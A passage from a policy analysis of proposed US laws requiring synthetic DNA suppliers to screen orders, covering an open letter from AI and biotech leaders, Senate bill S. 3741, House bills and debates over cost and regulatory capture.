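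They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief AI officer. Leproust signed for Twist Bioscience, as did executives from other DNA companies and the chair of the IGSC's board. The scientists included Esvelt, Drew Endy and David Baker, a 2024 Nobel laureate in chemistry. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work in Trump's White House until 2025, also signed.

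The letter acknowledges that evidence on how much AI currently contributes to biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but argues that the trend is clearer than the current level of risk and that screening was worthwhile before AI became a concern. This helps explain why its signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

They also want suppliers to record orders and the sequences they make. Investigators could then trace a threat that had passed the initial screening, and that possibility might deter some attackers. The letter urges Congress to act during its current session and encourages states to consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

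Legislators in California and New York have introduced such bills. In an opinion article in The Scientist, one of the signatories welcomes California's effort but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. States could prevent a patchwork by copying a common standard, though they might have to revise their laws whenever that standard changed.

Some signatories had commercial reasons to support the letter. The DNA companies already screen, so a mandate would raise their rivals' costs more than their own. AI companies would gain a safeguard against misuse of their models that another industry would largely pay for. The scientists and former officials who signed had no such obvious stake, but the companies' interests are a good reason to examine the details of any law the companies help to write.

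### What the Senate bill would require

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 29 January. The bill would bind companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA to anyone in the United States, wherever the companies are based, and those that make and sell synthesis machines in the country. It would apply regardless of the buyer's source of funding.

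The Commerce Department would have one year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Suppliers would have to screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern and verify customers' identity and legitimacy. Commerce could use a faster procedure to provisionally add a newly discovered danger to the list.

Commerce or an independent organisation could run a system that uses suppliers' reports of suspicious orders to detect related orders placed with different companies. The system would have to protect customers' privacy, and the bill would exempt customer information from public records requests.

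NIST would develop standards and test screening methods. Commerce would set up audits and unannounced red-team tests to check that suppliers comply. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem before it could lose its approved status.

The attorney general could sue suppliers that broke the screening rules or gave false information. A court could order a supplier to comply and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company, adjusted for inflation. The bill contains no criminal penalties.

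| | 2026 screening policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Companies selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines in the United States |
| Private buyers | Not covered | Covered through their suppliers |
| Who sets the list of sequences | NIST | Commerce, with technical help from NIST |
| Minimum order length | 50 nucleotides | Left to Commerce |
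| Orders spread across suppliers | Reports from Screeners and suppliers | A system for detecting related orders across companies |
| Records | At least eight years | No explicit requirement |
| Main penalties | Loss of funding for buyers | Court orders and damages against suppliers |
| Who can change it | The president | Congress, although Commerce can revise the rules |

The bill would close the largest gap in the policy, but it has weaknesses. It does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records of orders, which the open letter asks for, though Commerce might require some for audits. It does not mention machines already in laboratories. It also would not cover American companies' sales to customers abroad, which NTI wants Congress to include.

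The bill's drafting also has some gaps. The definition of a supplier mentions resellers of machines but not resellers of DNA, and the section on lawsuits refers to a paragraph on grace periods that does not exist. The bill would replace earlier voluntary federal guidelines but leaves unclear what would happen to a funding condition such as the 2026 policy. Its own version of that condition would apply to anyone who receives federal money, not just life sciences researchers.

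The bill's sponsors describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. The bill would give the White House science office 90 days to assess how federal agencies share responsibility for biosecurity and to plan improvements. NIST would also create a "sandbox", a controlled setting for testing new tools and approaches to regulation.

Senator Cotton's office lists endorsements of the bill from Twist Bioscience, IDT, Ginkgo Bioworks and the screening company Aclid. EBRC, which advised the White House on the policy that preceded the 2026 one, also supports it.

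### Cost, burden and regulatory capture

Supporters of a mandate argue that its benefits would easily exceed its costs. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. They expect a broadly similar result in the United States, where larger suppliers can spread their fixed costs over more orders.

This ratio depends on how likely a biological disaster is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood, neither of which anyone can measure well. If a pandemic would cost $5 trillion and screening costs $50 million a year, screening would pay for itself if it reduced the annual probability of a pandemic by one in 100,000. That seems a modest requirement, but there is no direct way to check whether screening meets it. The calculation is more useful for showing why a small reduction in risk could justify the expense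 than for establishing the exact return.

For researchers, the burden is mostly delay and paperwork. Hovde and colleagues interviewed suppliers and scientists, and nearly all said the biggest burden came from not knowing what counts as adequate screening. Suppliers did not know how much to spend, and scientists could not predict which orders a company would flag or what evidence it would accept. A single clear standard could therefore reduce the burden even while making screening mandatory.

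The Senate bill would allow faster reviews for established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. Hovde and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, which they compare to airline passenger pre-screening, for laboratories already registered to work with dangerous pathogens. Legitimate researchers would not have to prove themselves repeatedly, but suppliers would still have to confirm that an order came from the approved laboratory.

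The remaining objection is that large companies could use a mandate to keep out smaller competitors. Hovde and colleagues are unpersuaded, arguing that four large suppliers already compete fiercely for bulk orders, while dozens of smaller ones specialise in long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free screening tools also make it cheaper for a new company to comply.

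Mehta and Hopkins take the danger more seriously, because large companies can more easily afford to comply. They support a mandate, but want public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services so small suppliers need not build their own systems. Their caution seems justified, because free software does not cover the cost of expert reviewers or audits, and under a mandate small suppliers could no longer avoid those costs by giving up federally funded customers. The risk is a reason to design the rules carefully, for example by offering small companies technical help, as the Senate bill does.

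### Bills in the House and the end of the current Congress

H.R. 10197, introduced on 31 August 2026, aims to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker PolicySoup. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI says this bill and the Senate bill are both bipartisan and each have strengths, and it wants their sponsors to combine them.

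In NTI's version, every supplier, reseller and benchtop synthesizer manufacturer would have to screen, regardless of who pays for the order. Commerce would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test screening tools, including against AI-designed sequences. This would put the policy's approach to verification into a law that covers private buyers.

A narrower bill, *H.R. 3029* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has made more progress. It would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for NIST's work on DNA screening standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill as a way to improve biosecurity "without regulation", because the standards would be voluntary. The House considered it under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the Senate received it on 21 July, according to the legislative tracker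 BillTrack50.

H.R. 3029 could help with the policy's most obvious practical problem, NIST's uncertain funding, but even if it became law, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. H.R. 3029 would not require any supplier to screen.

The Senate's mandatory screening bill was still in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th)* (2026). Neither mandatory bill had become law when NTI called for a combined version on 12 November. Mehta and Hopkins warn that disputes between committees can stop even bipartisan bills, which could happen to screening because the House bills went through different committees.

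The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Supporters can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it has to start again in committee. H.R. 3029 already succeeds a 2024 bill that *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists as defunct. NTI is aiming for a combined bill to become law early in the next Congress. Even on that schedule, Commerce would have a year to write the rules, so a duty to screen private orders would probably not take effect before 2028.
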